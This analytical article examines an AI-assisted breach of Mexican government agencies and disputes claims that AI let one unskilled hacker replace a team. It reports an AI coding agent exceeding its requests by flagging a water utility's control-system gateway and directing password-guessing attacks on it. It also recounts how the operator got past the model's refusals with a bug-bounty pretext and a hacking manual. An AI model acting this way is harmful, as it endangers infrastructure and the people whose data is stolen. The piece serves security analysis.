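# Did AI let one hacker replace a team? The breach of Mexican government agencies, 2025–2026

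## The breach and the people who investigated it

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unidentified, Spanish-speaking attacker broke into the computer systems of Mexican federal, state and municipal bodies and copied large amounts of personal data, most of it tax and civil-registry records. Gambit Security, the Israeli start-up that uncovered the campaign, says the attacker breached at least nine organisations. The attacker used two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to do much of the technical work.

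The case became well known because of the role of AI and the number of people reportedly involved. In April 2026 Gambit attributed the whole campaign to a single operator (the person or persons directing an attack, as distinct from the AI models they use). Others in the security industry drew a general lesson from the case. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* described AI as "the operational core of the attack". Gambit's researchers used a milder phrase, "a hybrid, human-directed operation", as quoted in *USMCA in the age of AI* (Miranda, 2026). The disagreement matters because, on the stronger reading, one person with two AI accounts can now do what used to take a team of specialists, and far more people are able to attack a government than before.

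### The two AI products

A language model on its own only produces text. Claude Code, which Anthropic sells as a tool for writing software, connects a model to the user's command line so that it can also act. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*, a study of this attacker and a second one in Brazil, describes how this works. The user types an instruction, called a prompt, and the tool sends it to Claude, the model, which runs on Anthropic's servers. Claude's reply contains commands (instructions for a computer), which the tool runs before sending the results back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or the user steps in, so one prompt can lead to many commands. A model connected to tools in this way is called an AI agent.

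The attacker also had the agent keep notes in a separate folder for each victim. A language model starts each session with no memory of the last one, so the agent could read these notes to see what it had already done to a network and continue from there.

The attacker used GPT-4.1, which could not act on the servers itself, to analyse data. They reached it through OpenAI's API, which lets a program send text to the model and receive replies automatically. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of Gambit's technical report, describes how a custom program collected data from servers inside the federal tax authority, including running processes, settings, passwords and keys. The program sent this data to GPT-4.1, which produced structured reports on what each server was and how an intruder might use it. The attacker ended up with 2,597 reports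 on 305 servers and could feed the findings back to Claude. The program had about 17,000 lines of code, and *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, attributes all of them to Claude.

Early coverage was vaguer about OpenAI's part. The Bloomberg story that broke the news, which ran in Claims Journal as *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), said the attacker turned to "ChatGPT", OpenAI's consumer chatbot, whenever Claude ran into trouble or needed more information. That suggests a person typing questions into a chat window. The technical report instead describes GPT-4.1 working through servers in bulk. The difference matters a great deal for how many people the attack needed, because a program can send each server's data without anyone sitting at a chat window. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican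 agencies* identified the right model early on. OpenAI told Bloomberg that its tools had refused to comply with the attacker's attempts to break its rules. This is hard to reconcile with 2,597 finished reports, unless the refusals concerned other requests.

### The stages of an intrusion

Break-ins of this kind mostly follow the same course, whoever or whatever types the commands.

Government bodies run servers that face the internet, such as taxpayer portals, and old software on these servers often has publicly known flaws. A public catalogue gives each known flaw a CVE number. To get in, an attacker scans for machines with an unrepaired flaw from this catalogue and then runs an exploit, code that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Gambit recovered 20 exploit scripts written for 20 different CVEs, and SOCRadar lists software that its makers no longer supported among the things that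 let the attacker in.

A working exploit lets the attacker run commands on the victim's server remotely, which is called remote code execution. These commands usually run under an account with few rights, so the attacker next tries to get administrator rights. On one server in this campaign, Claude found a weakly protected scheduled task and gained full control of the machine by altering it.

The data usually isn't on the server that faces the internet, so an attacker has to move from one compromised machine to others inside the same network, which is called lateral movement. In this breach, the attacker did so largely with stolen passwords. Portnox, a company that sells network access controls and so has a commercial interest in this account, says the attacker used passwords left in configuration files to get into databases, and passwords cracked on one server to get into a neighboring one.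 The attacker also set up tunnels, which relay traffic through a machine the attacker already controls, so that an AI agent outside the network can send commands to computers with no direct connection to the internet.

Finally, intruders find the valuable databases, copy them and send the copies out, a step known as exfiltration. Those who plan to return also leave hidden software behind. According to Gambit, the attacker planted rootkits, programs that conceal an intruder's presence, across 20 state agencies in Jalisco.

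### From November to February

The operator began preparing in November 2025. SOCRadar reports that by the time of the first attack, they had a structured project, prewritten prompts and pre-approved commands.

On 27 December the operator opened a session by presenting the work as part of a legal bug bounty, a scheme in which organisations pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems. Claude objected to instructions about deleting logs, and the operator then supplied a long hacking manual. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* gives the date and describes the manual. Once it had the manual, Claude complied with most requests, though it continued to refuse some throughout the campaign. The first target was the Servicio de Administración Tributaria (SAT), the federal tax authority. A command was running on a live government server about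 40 minutes after Claude's first refusal.

The attack then spread fast. Trend Micro found from the attacker's conversations with the AI that the attacker had compromised six Mexican government entities by 4 January, within nine days. Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), the company's first post on the case, reports that all nine victims were breached within a month of the first intrusion. Some of this spread looks improvised. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Bloomberg that the attacker wanted as many government identities as possible and kept asking Claude where else to find them. Gambit did not know what the attacker meant to do, or did, with them.

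In January the attacker got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. While mapping that network, Claude found a gateway to the utility's operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The attacker had not asked it to look for one. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude classed the gateway as a high-value target, recommended guessing its password, and directed two rounds of automated attempts. All of them failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had got into the control systems. The attacker also had little success moving through the office network, because the utility had patched its software and managed its passwords better than most of the other victims.

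Besides copying files from the tax authority, the attacker forged certificates of tax status. Miranda describes a small web application, built by Claude at the attacker's request, that looked up taxpayers in the authority's live systems. The attacker used it to fill in the certificates with real, current data. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026), the forgeries' cryptographic signature was invalid, so a computer check would have caught them, but a clerk comparing them by eye would probably have accepted them.

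The activity Gambit documents ends in mid-February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* dates Gambit's first post to 24 February, and the Bloomberg story followed a day later. The full technical report, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*, came out on 10 April. Most later accounts rely on it, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites it in a study of other intrusions in Mexico from April 2026 onwards.

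### The victims and the losses

SOCRadar took the following list from the technical report. The figures are Gambit's.

| Organisation | Level | What the attacker took or controlled, according to Gambit |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, the tax authority | Federal | 195 million taxpayer records; 52 million directory records; passwords for the whole network domain; access to 305 servers |
| National Electoral Institute (INE) | Federal | 13,800 voter-card records copied; an estimated tens of millions within reach |
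| Mexico City civil registry | Mexico City | About 220 million civil records; hundreds of judicial records; thousands of employee credentials |
| Mexico City health department | Mexico City | An exploited email server |
| State of Mexico | State | 15.5 million vehicle records; 3.6 million property-owner records; millions of population-registry entries |
| Jalisco | State | 50,000 patient records; 17,000 records of domestic-violence victims; control of the state's virtual servers, including 37 database servers |
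| Michoacán | State | 2.28 million property records; 2,000 user accounts with readable passwords |
| Tamaulipas | State | Control of the directory that manages users and passwords |
| Monterrey water utility (SADM) | Municipal | 3,500 procurement records; 5,000 vendor bid records |

The extent of the breach varied widely by victim. Gambit reports access at Tamaulipas and the Mexico City health department but gives no count of stolen records. At the electoral institute, the attacker could have copied more than a thousand times as much data as they did. In Monterrey, the attacker took a few thousand business documents. Most of the headline total comes from the tax authority and the Mexico City registry. That total counts records, several of which can belong to the same person. Bloomberg put the size of all the stolen data at 150 gigabytes.

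The electoral institute and Jalisco, both on the list, denied a breach when Bloomberg asked. Other counts are higher. Security Affairs reported ten agencies and a financial institution, and Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports eleven government organisations plus the utility.

### Who examined what

Three security companies have worked on evidence from the attack itself, and most of what they describe comes from the attacker's side.

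Gambit found the case more or less by accident. Its researchers were trying out new ways of monitoring hackers' online activity when they came across publicly accessible traces of several attacks. These included a long series of conversations between an attacker and Claude about Mexican government systems. The attacker had made a serious security mistake by leaving them exposed. Gambit recovered the logged prompts and commands, the GPT-4.1 reports, the exploits, and more than 400 other attack scripts from the attacker's servers. These records are unusually good evidence of what the AI contributed. Investigators normally have to reconstruct an intrusion from traces on the victim's machines, and those traces rarely show whether a person or an AI wrote a command. The prompt logs show both what the operator asked for and what the model did in response.

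Gambit also has a commercial interest in the breach. Its founders, Alon Gromakov and two other veterans of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, announced $61 million in funding on the same day that Bloomberg ran the story. In its February post, Gambit uses the breach to argue that companies should put less effort into preventing attacks and more into recovering from them, which is Gambit's business. The post also refers to "a small group of individuals", while the April report describes a single operator. None of this makes the logs less real, but it is a reason to distinguish the recovered material from Gambit's interpretation of it.

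Trend Micro, a much larger and older security company, had been tracking an attacker it called SHADOW-AETHER-040. It found a command-and-control server, the machine an attacker uses to direct compromised computers, that had been left open by bad settings and contained the attacker's conversations with the AI agent. When Gambit's technical report appeared, Trend Micro compared the report's technical fingerprints with its own and concluded that both companies were looking at the same actor. This is the best outside support for Gambit's account, but it covers only six government entities over nine days, compared with Gambit's nine over seven weeks. Trend Micro also saw the attacker targeting airlines, retailers and financial firms in Latin America, which are not on Gambit's list of government victims.

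Gambit asked the third company, Dragos, to assess how close the attacker had come to Monterrey's water controls. Its analysts reviewed more than 350 artifacts from that intrusion, most of them malicious scripts that the AI had written. Because Dragos was assisting with Gambit's investigation, its findings are better read as a second expert opinion on part of Gambit's collection than as a separate discovery. That opinion is still useful because Dragos knows industrial systems and was openly trying to temper talk of autonomous AI attacks on infrastructure. Dragos found no overlap between this attacker and any group it knew.

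The AI companies have published little from their own records. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. It agreed that the attacker had eventually got past Claude's safeguards. OpenAI also banned accounts. Both companies' statements support the claim that the attacker used their products against Mexican targets, but neither company said how many people were behind the accounts.

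## What is claimed, premise by premise

Commentators have drawn two conclusions from the Mexican breach and often treat them as one. The first is that a single person did the work of a team. The second is that whoever carried out the breach had little skill. Either could be true without the other, since an expert working alone might do a team's work, and five beginners with AI might break into a tax authority.

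### Who compared the attacker to a team

The security company Check Point has claimed several times, in stronger and weaker forms, that AI let one hacker replace a team. Its most careful version is in Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), dated 26 May. The digest lists "one operator reaching the operational footprint of an advanced team" as an example of how AI has changed the scale of attacks. This compares how far one operator got with how far a team usually gets, and leaves open whether the operator could have done it without AI. Check Point Research also acknowledges that scanning networks, trying passwords in bulk and lateral movement all predate AI. In its view, AI has changed the speed and scale of attacks and the range of knowledge an attacker can call on.

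In its blog post about the digest, Check Point goes further, writing that AI automatically handled the mental work of "what would previously have required a skilled team". The word "required" implies that without AI, even a capable individual with enough time could not have done the work. The digest has no comparison with earlier breaches to support this claim. Check Point also relies on Gambit for the facts of the breach, so it has no separate evidence about what the operator could have done without AI.

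In July the company returned to the case in Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). The case study mentions neither teams nor skill and mostly gives counts, such as 1,088 prompts that led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. The press release for the report, Check Point's *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026), makes a much stronger claim. In it, Lotem Finkelstein, a vice president at Check Point Research, says that AI itself is now running operations "that once required a skilled team". The May claim was that a person had reached a team's footprint, but Finkelstein's statement doesn't mention a person. Finkelstein was speaking about the year's cases in general, but the Mexican breach is the only intrusion the press release describes in any detail.

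News outlets repeated the claim in sharper terms. The Standard CIO's *Ataques con IA* (2026), an article in the Spanish-language trade press, reported Check Point as warning that AI now gives one person the operating capacity of a whole criminal team. It also listed the specialists such a team used to need: developers, analysts, network operators and experts in exploiting software flaws. That list isn't in Check Point's digest, but it is useful because it shows that "team" means people who each know something the others don't. Hackread used the phrase "single-handedly do the work of a whole team". Gadget Review's *Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Breach Multiple Government Agencies* said AI did in hours what should have taken teams of specialists weeks. The campaign lasted about seven weeks, so the hours can only refer to single steps.

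Gambit's wording changed between February and April. *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack, Exposing Roughly 195 Million Identities* (Apostol, 2026) quotes the company as saying in February that AI "functioned as the operational team". Gambit's post that month also mentioned a small group of attackers, so the AI "team" was in addition to several humans. In the April report, as paraphrased by Live Science, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, Eyal Sela, suggested that AI may help small groups work at the speed and scale of a larger crew. This is a much more modest claim than one person replacing a team of specialists.

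A narrower version of the claim is about analysts only. Expert Insights, writing about the April report, compares the pace of the work to that of "a team of human analysts". A Straits Times story, which Hiru News reposted, covers Check Point's July report and makes the same comparison for the volume of data one operator could process. This version is the easiest to accept. It covers the sorting and reading of data, most of which GPT-4.1 did, but not the break-ins.

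### Who called the attacker unskilled

SlashGear's *How Hackers Used A Popular AI To Steal A Mountain Of* (March 2026) makes the plainest claim about skill, that the attack needed "relatively little technical knowledge" because the attacker only had to write prompts in ordinary language. It refers to "a group of attackers", so it does not claim that one person did the work. SlashGear took its facts from VentureBeat's coverage of Gambit's research, and it credits Claude with the thousands of target reports that GPT-4.1 produced. Its reasoning is also weak, because the dispute is over how much technical knowledge it takes to decide what to type next when a server is half-compromised, even if the prompt itself is in ordinary Spanish.

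Miranda, writing for the Thomson Reuters Institute, makes both claims but describes the attacker's skill in more than one way. According to the summary above the article, even "a relatively unskilled hacker" can carry out a breach like this one. In the article, Miranda credits the attacker with "intermediate knowledge of cybersecurity" and advanced use of AI tools, but finds "a striking lack of technical literacy" in a loosely worded request for a program. The article's descriptions are compatible if the attacker understood networks but was not a programmer, though such a person would not be unskilled. Miranda also writes that a much smaller group, or one person, can now do in days what used to take a network of hackers months.

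Hayadan's *Artificial intelligence helped amateur hackers break into government servers in Mexico* makes the strongest claim, calling the hackers amateurs in its headline. Like SlashGear, it describes more than one attacker. It also reports that the attacker admitted to Claude that they did not understand the tax authority's login system, though an expert from outside the authority might not have understood it either.

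Curtis Simpson of Gambit told Claims Journal that the AI-written reports told "the human operator exactly which internal targets to attack next". This describes the help the AI offered but doesn't show whether the operator needed it. An operator who could have picked the targets unaided would have received the same reports.

Check Point's statements about skill concern attackers in general. Its blog post says AI is lowering "the skill threshold" for sophisticated attacks, and the digest says expertise on demand "lowers the entry requirement". The July report says the barrier between capable attackers and the rest "has been compressing steadily", while Finkelstein's press statement says it "is disappearing". However, the July report also says AI makes a skilled attacker faster but "doesn't replace the judgment a human still needs". Its example is a ransomware gang called The Gentlemen, whose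 administrator built a management tool in three days with AI but warned the other members, "you still need to understand what you are doing."

In its May digest, Check Point Research puts people who argue on criminal forums about which AI model to use at the "lower-skill end". It describes more advanced attackers as combining several models and building automated pipelines for repetitive analysis. The Mexican operator did both, and so by this rough measure belongs nearer the advanced end.

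The table sets out how those who retold Gambit's findings described this particular attack.

| Source | Number of attackers | A team's work? | Little skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point Research, May digest | One | Yes, in reach | Only of attackers in general |
| Check Point, blog post | One | Yes, a team was previously required | Only of attackers in general |
| The Standard CIO | One | Yes, with a list of specialists | Only of attackers in general |
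| Hiru News | One | Yes, for processing data | Only of attackers in general |
| Live Science | A small group | Yes, a larger crew | No |
| SlashGear | A group | No | Yes |
| Miranda | One | Yes, a network of hackers | Both "relatively unskilled" and "intermediate" |

Here, only Miranda makes both claims about this attacker, and the article's own description of what the attacker knew weakens one of them.

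### Saving labour and supplying skill

The two claims are based on different ways AI can help an attacker. One is labour substitution, where AI does work a skilled person could have done, so the job needs fewer people or hours. The other is skill substitution, where AI supplies knowledge the operator lacks, so a less able person can do the job.

Check Point's July report contains an example of each without the other. VoidLink is a set of tools for controlling hacked Linux machines, with more than 30 add-ons for use after a break-in. One developer produced about 88,000 lines of code in under a week with a commercial AI coding tool, although VoidLink's quality had led Check Point's researchers to assume that several people had spent months on it. The developer wrote detailed specifications and had the AI write, test and refine the code to match them. This is labour substitution, because the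 developer evidently knew what a good tool of this kind should contain and used AI to build it faster and without colleagues.

FunkSec, a ransomware group that Check Point Research studied in late 2024, is an example of skill substitution. AI probably helped a relatively inexperienced developer there write an encryption tool beyond their own ability. One competent programmer can write such a tool, so AI replaced missing skill rather than a team.

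The phrase "team of specialists" blurs this distinction, because a team brings both more hours and more kinds of knowledge. An expert in breaking into websites may know little about databases or how large organisations manage their passwords, and would normally need colleagues who do. If AI fills those gaps, it is supplying skill to someone who is already skilled. The digest's phrase "cross-domain expertise on demand" describes this case better than either "expert" or "amateur" would.

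Both kinds of substitution can also occur in the same attack. Dragos found that the operator showed no meaningful knowledge of operational technology, and that Claude supplied this knowledge when it recognised the water utility's gateway. That is skill substitution, though the attempt on the gateway failed. Dragos also judged that AI had cut the time needed to build attack tools from days or weeks to hours. This is labour substitution if the operator could have built the tools without AI, and both kinds if not.

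Labour substitution lets people who can already break into a government do so more often or without partners, while skill substitution lets new people do it. The common phrase "lower barrier to entry" can mean either, since an attack that needs fewer people and less money is also easier to attempt. The Standard CIO uses it largely in the labour sense, but a reader could easily take it to mean that amateurs can now break into governments.

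### The argument in five steps

Nobody has set out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from the statements above, it has five premises:

1. There was one operator.
2. AI did most of the work.
3. The operator had little skill.
4. Without AI, the result would have needed a team of specialists.
5. The case is typical of what AI now allows.

The claim that AI let one person do a team's work depends on premises 1, 2 and 4, and would still hold if the operator were an expert. The claim that AI let an unskilled attacker do that work depends on premises 2 and 3, and would still hold if there were three such attackers. Applying either claim beyond Mexico also requires premise 5.

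**One operator.** Evidence for this would include a single set of accounts, the same writing habits in every session, and gaps in activity when one person would be asleep. Messages between accomplices, or prompts in two different styles arriving at the same moment, would count against it. Overlapping sessions alone would prove little, because one person can leave an AI agent working and turn to another. Even complete logs could miss an accomplice who bought passwords or sold the data without ever typing a prompt. OODA Loop's *AI-Driven Cyberattack on Mexico Couldn’t Breach OT Systems* attributes the attack to a "small, unknown band of hackers" rather than one person.

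Whether the AI did **most of the work** depends on what is counted. Gambit credits Claude with about three-quarters of the remote activity, but such a figure counts a command that lists the files in a folder the same as one that opens a taxpayer database. Decisions such as which agency to attack, which lead to drop, and whether to believe what the model reports matter more, but they are harder to count. Long runs of successful commands after a vague prompt would support the premise, especially if the AI chose its own targets and fixed its own mistakes. Prompts that dictated each step, scripts that the operator brought along, or frequent help from the operator when the AI got stuck would weigh against it.

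**Little skill.** An operator who asks what basic results mean or misses the model's mistakes probably lacks skill, while one who corrects the model or chooses sensibly between its suggestions probably has some. Sloppy prompts are poor evidence, since an expert can be vague and let the model fill in the details. An exposed server is also ambiguous evidence. Unit 42 found an exposed AI chat interface in the later Mexican intrusions it studied and took it as a sign that the attackers lacked "operational maturity", but a person can be good at breaking in and careless about hiding it. Directing AI is a separate skill, and may matter more than it seems. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of how attackers use AI, concludes that an attacker's skill largely determines how much they get out of it. If that holds in general, the breach of nine agencies is a reason to doubt that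 the operator was a novice.

**A team without AI.** Logs cannot show whether the attack would have needed a team without AI, because they record only what happened. A fair comparison would assume that an attacker without AI still had ordinary hacking software, which automated much of the scanning and password-guessing long before language models. The premise would be stronger if all earlier breaches of this breadth had taken groups, or if the attack had needed several specialities at once. It would be weaker if individuals had done comparable damage without AI, or if the victims' defences were so poor that one competent person could have got through them.

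The answer also depends on whether "the result" includes speed. Miranda says months were cut to days, and Gadget Review says weeks were cut to hours. But a lone hacker can make up for missing colleagues by taking longer, so someone who could rob the same nine agencies alone in a year would not need a team. Speed matters only if a slower attacker would have failed, for instance because somebody would have noticed the intrusion or fixed the flaws first.

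**One premise is that the breach is a typical case.** Check Point wrote in a blog post that the Mexican method is "almost certainly being replicated elsewhere", and Check Point Research says in its July summary that AI-run attacks have spread from nation states to ordinary criminals. Finding other lone attackers who had a similar reach against different kinds of victim would be good evidence for this. Experiments that gave the same task to people with and without AI would be better, since they could also distinguish AI's effect on labour from its effect on skill. The premise would be doubtful if AI-assisted attacks kept failing against well-maintained systems or succeeded only for experts.

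The known cases are a skewed sample, however. Every operation in Check Point's May digest came to light because the attackers made mistakes or because an AI company was monitoring its own users. Careless attackers are therefore likely to be overrepresented, which makes those who use AI look less skilled than they are. Failed attempts probably attract less attention, which makes AI look more effective than it is. The cases also differ in what AI did. The digest's other main intrusion case is a mass-hacking platform called Bissa Scanner, with more than 900 confirmed compromises. Claude helped its operator understand and improve the scanning software and pick out the most valuable access, but was not directly involved in the break-ins. The case shows that criminals are putting commercial AI to serious use, but it is little evidence of whether AI can replace a team during an intrusion.

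## What was breached, and by how many people

Gambit concluded that there was one operator from the same recovered files it used to list the victims and count the records. The victims and records are easier to check than the number of operators, and checking them gives some idea of how carefully Gambit handled the files. Three of the nine listed victims deny that anyone broke in.

### Nine agencies or more

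In the press release for its public launch on 25 February, Gambit Security (2026) gave two different counts of victims: nine government institutions in the subheading, and ten government bodies and one financial institution further down. Gambit also gave different numbers of attackers in different documents.

| Date in 2026 | Gambit's document | Victims | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Blog post | The tax authority and at least eight other government bodies | "a small group of individuals" |
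| 25 February | Press release | Nine institutions in the subheading; ten government bodies and a financial institution in the text | "an individual actor" |
| 10 April | Technical report | Nine government bodies | One operator |

The April list may omit the financial institution simply because it covers only government bodies. Trend Micro saw this attacker target financial companies too, so a financial victim would not be surprising. The missing tenth government body is harder to explain. Retellings made the figures even less clear. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*, for example, counted the financial institution as one of the ten agencies.

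The difference between nine and eleven isn't very important, because the total depends on what counts as one victim. Jalisco counts as one, though Gambit says the attacker planted hidden software in 20 of the state's agencies. Counting those agencies separately would raise the total from nine to 28. Trend Micro's six entities don't conflict with Gambit's nine, because Trend Micro's count stops on 4 January and the attack continued for weeks afterward.

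A later report is easy to mistake for an account of this case. On 6 June, e-consulta's *Hackean 9 dependencias mexicanas y roban 405 millones de registros, reportan* (2026) reported the theft of 405 million records from nine Mexican bodies. The matching number of bodies appears to be a coincidence. Of the bodies e-consulta names, which include the national university, a public health service and a state lender, only the tax authority is also on Gambit's list.

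### Why 195 million records are not 195 million people

The tax authority's 195 million records outnumber Mexico's inhabitants by more than 60 million. The 2020 census counted about 126 million people, including children. *Mexican Government Disputes 2.3TB Breach Claims From Chronus Hacktivists* (2026), an article on a different leak, equates 36 million people with 28% of the population, which implies a more recent total of about 129 million.

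Part of the explanation is that companies have taxpayer numbers too. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) describes the records as covering "individuals and entities". The rest could be duplicates and old entries the registry has kept for people who have died and firms that have closed. Gambit's press release nevertheless refers to "195 million identities", which most readers will take to mean people.

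The same problem arises with the Mexico City civil registry, where Gambit's April count was about 220 million records for a city of some nine million people. Births, marriages and deaths going back generations would account for many of them. In February, Gambit had reported 295 civil records, and Live Science repeated the figure. Gambit probably left out the word "million", but 295 million would not match the April count either.

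It is also unclear how many of these records the attacker copied. Thomson Reuters describes the taxpayer records as exposed, ai-era.pages.dev's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes them as accessed, and VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* reports that the attacker stole hundreds of millions of citizen records. The tax and civil-registry records total 415 million. If the 150 gigabytes reported stolen held nothing else, each record would average about 360 bytes, enough for a name, an identity number and an address, but not for a tax return or a scanned birth certificate. Compression would fit several times more data into that space, and the 150 gigabytes is a February figure that may not cover everything. Still, either most of the stolen records were very short or the attacker could reach many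 more than they took.

The record counts are nearly irrelevant to how many people the attack needed. Once an intruder can query a database, copying 195 million rows takes more time and disk space than copying 195, but hardly more people. The number of separate networks the attacker got into is a better measure of the work involved.

### What the Mexican authorities said

No Mexican agency seems to have publicly confirmed Gambit's account. The tax authority had not commented when Bloomberg first published the story, but later said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, according to the updated version in The Star, *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026). The electoral institute said it had identified no breach or unauthorised access in recent months.

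Jalisco's state government also denied a breach and said that only federal networks were affected. The only federal bodies on Gambit's list are the tax authority and the electoral institute, so unless Jalisco meant another federal network, its statement contradicts their denials. According to Claims Journal, the other five victims that Bloomberg named did not immediately comment.

The federal digital agency did not comment on the breaches either, and told Bloomberg only that cybersecurity was a priority. A few weeks earlier, before Gambit's disclosure, it had issued a much firmer denial in a separate case. On 30 January a hacktivist group called Chronus posted 2.3 terabytes of data that it said came from at least 25 Mexican institutions. Particle.news' *Mexico’s Digital Agency Says No New Federal Data Leak After ‘Chronus’ Claims* reports that the agency said nobody had compromised the core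 federal systems, and that the files came from obsolete platforms run by outside vendors for state or decentralised bodies.

Particle.news' *Mexico Opens Probe Into Suspected Breach of Public Personal Data* reports that the federal anticorruption ministry opened a possibly related investigation on 31 December, four days after the operator's first recorded session against the tax authority. The ministry kept the inquiry confidential and did not say which agencies it concerned. Press reports, based on deep-web posts, named the tax authority, the social security institute and a government jobs website. When Bloomberg asked about the breach in February, it could not establish whether the December inquiry was connected.

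Valverde, writing in March, treats the two as the same matter. That may be right, since Gambit said in its press release that the breach "was already known" and that only the method was new. But Gambit didn't say who had known, and of the three institutions in those press reports, only the tax authority is on Gambit's list. The ministry could pass its findings to federal prosecutors. No findings, arrest or later admission seem to have become public.

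### How far the denials hold up

The tax authority's denial depends on its access logs, which this attacker had ways to evade. Access logs mainly record who signed in, so someone using a stolen password appears as the employee it belongs to, and the attacker relied heavily on stolen passwords. Trend Micro also describes the attacker installing web shells, small hidden pages on a victim's web server that accept commands from outside. An intruder who uses one may never sign in. The attacker had also planned from the start to delete logs. The anticorruption ministry was trying to determine whether the suspected leaks came from outsiders or from staff misusing their credentials, which suggests that the logs didn't make the difference obvious.

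The electoral institute said only that it had not identified a breach, which would be true even if it had missed one. Gambit says the attacker copied 13,800 voter-card records there, few enough for the institute to overlook. Jalisco's denial is the hardest to explain as an oversight, because Gambit says the attacker controlled the state's virtual servers. Either the state had not looked closely when Bloomberg contacted it, or Gambit overstates what the attacker controlled.

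Trend Micro's findings are less helpful here than they could be because they do not name the six government entities. The tax authority is very probably one of them, since Trend Micro dates the first compromises to 27 December, the day Gambit says the operator set Claude to work on the tax authority. There is no similar evidence for the electoral institute or Jalisco. The Dragos findings cover only the Monterrey utility. The attackers did breach its office network, as Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports, and the utility had not denied it.

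Dragos worked from Gambit's material, and Trend Micro may have read some of the same files. Trend Micro found its conversations on an exposed server but does not say whether Gambit read the same server. If Gambit did, its findings and Trend Micro's agree partly because they come from the same files. Trend Micro also has some evidence of its own, including a backdoor, a program for getting back into a compromised machine, that earlier reports on the case had not mentioned. It found a Windows version of the backdoor on VirusTotal, a public service where people upload suspicious files for scanning.

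Anthropic's statement is stronger support in one respect, because the company had a strong reason to dispute that its product had helped someone break into a government, and it did not. The evidence that somebody used Claude to break into several Mexican government networks is very strong, and the tax authority's denial does little to weaken it. For the electoral institute and Jalisco, the evidence still comes mainly from Gambit.

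### Gambit's money

Gambit announced the breach and its $61 million in funding in the same press release, with the breach in the subheading. SecurityWeek's *Gambit Security Emerges From Stealth With $61 Million in Funding* describes the money as seed and Series A funding combined, and Calcalist's *Unit 8200 veterans raise $56 million for Gambit* reports a new round of $56 million, a year after a first round of $5 million. Gambit's product checks whether a company could restore its systems after an attack. Gambit says that only about 5% of the systems it has examined would withstand ransomware.

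Prevention worked better in this campaign than Gambit's sales argument suggests. In the February post that argues for recovery over prevention, Gambit wrote that "no amount of prevention investment would have made this attack impossible". That may be literally true, since even the well-run Monterrey utility lost control of part of its office network. But the attacker got little further there, and Trend Micro describes other targets where the attacker failed because the AI couldn't find a way to move through a well-configured network.

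Gambit's commercial interest is a reason to be wary of its adjectives and its choice of units, such as "identities" for records, but not a good reason to think it invented the breach. Trend Micro sells the kind of preventive security that Gambit says has become less effective. The two companies therefore benefit from drawing opposite lessons from the attack, yet they agree that it took place. According to VPNCentral, Gambit also held back its full report until April to give the victims more time to respond. Its April count of nine victims was lower than the highest count it had given at launch, which would be surprising if it were inflating its numbers.

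### Whether a government was behind it

Press reports conflict on whether a foreign government was involved, apparently because Engadget made an error. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* said that Gambit had suggested a possible tie to a foreign government, citing Bloomberg. But Bloomberg had reported that Gambit had not attributed the attack to any particular group and that its researchers did not believe a foreign government was involved. Gambit's blog post from the day before said outright, twice, that this was not a nation state. Gambit's press release did describe AI as working as "a nation-state-level team", but that was a comparison of ability.

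Gambit's February statements gave no reasons for ruling out a government. The forged tax certificates suggest fraud more than espionage, and Dragos could not match the attacker to any group it knew, though a new state-backed group would not match either. A daily.dev summary of an article in the trade publication Dark Reading calls the attackers "a small hacktivist group". Hacktivists break into systems to make a political point and usually publicise it, as Chronus did. Nothing else in the record of this breach points to a political motive.

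### One attacker or several

Gambit called the attackers a small group on 24 February and an individual on 25 February, and explained neither description at the time. The single-operator description therefore predates Gambit's later analysis of the files. The April report deserves more weight than the two February documents because it is the technical account and Gambit had six more weeks with the files before publishing it.

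Several outlets described the attackers as a group, but they add little evidence that there was one. Fixed Intel's *Cyberattack on Mexico's Gov't Agencies Highlight AI Threat* reproduces the standfirst of the Dark Reading article, which refers to "a handful of cyberattackers". OODA Loop wrote of "only a few people" and took its list of victims from Gambit. Live Science published its story after the April report and still attributed the claim of a "small group" to Gambit. However, a passage it quotes as coming from the April report matches the February blog post word for word, including the 295 civil records. The "small group" probably comes from the February post too. If so, the story is not evidence that Gambit still believed in a group in April.

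Trend Micro, the only other company known to have read the attacker's conversations with Claude, described the attacker as a Spanish-speaking "individual or group". This may just be its standard wording, since it used the same phrase for the Portuguese-speaking attacker in Brazil, but it did not commit to a single person.

Judging by the logs, one person could have done all the typing. Check Point reports 1,088 prompts in 34 sessions, or about 32 prompts per session. Over the seven-week campaign, that averages about 22 prompts and less than one session a day.

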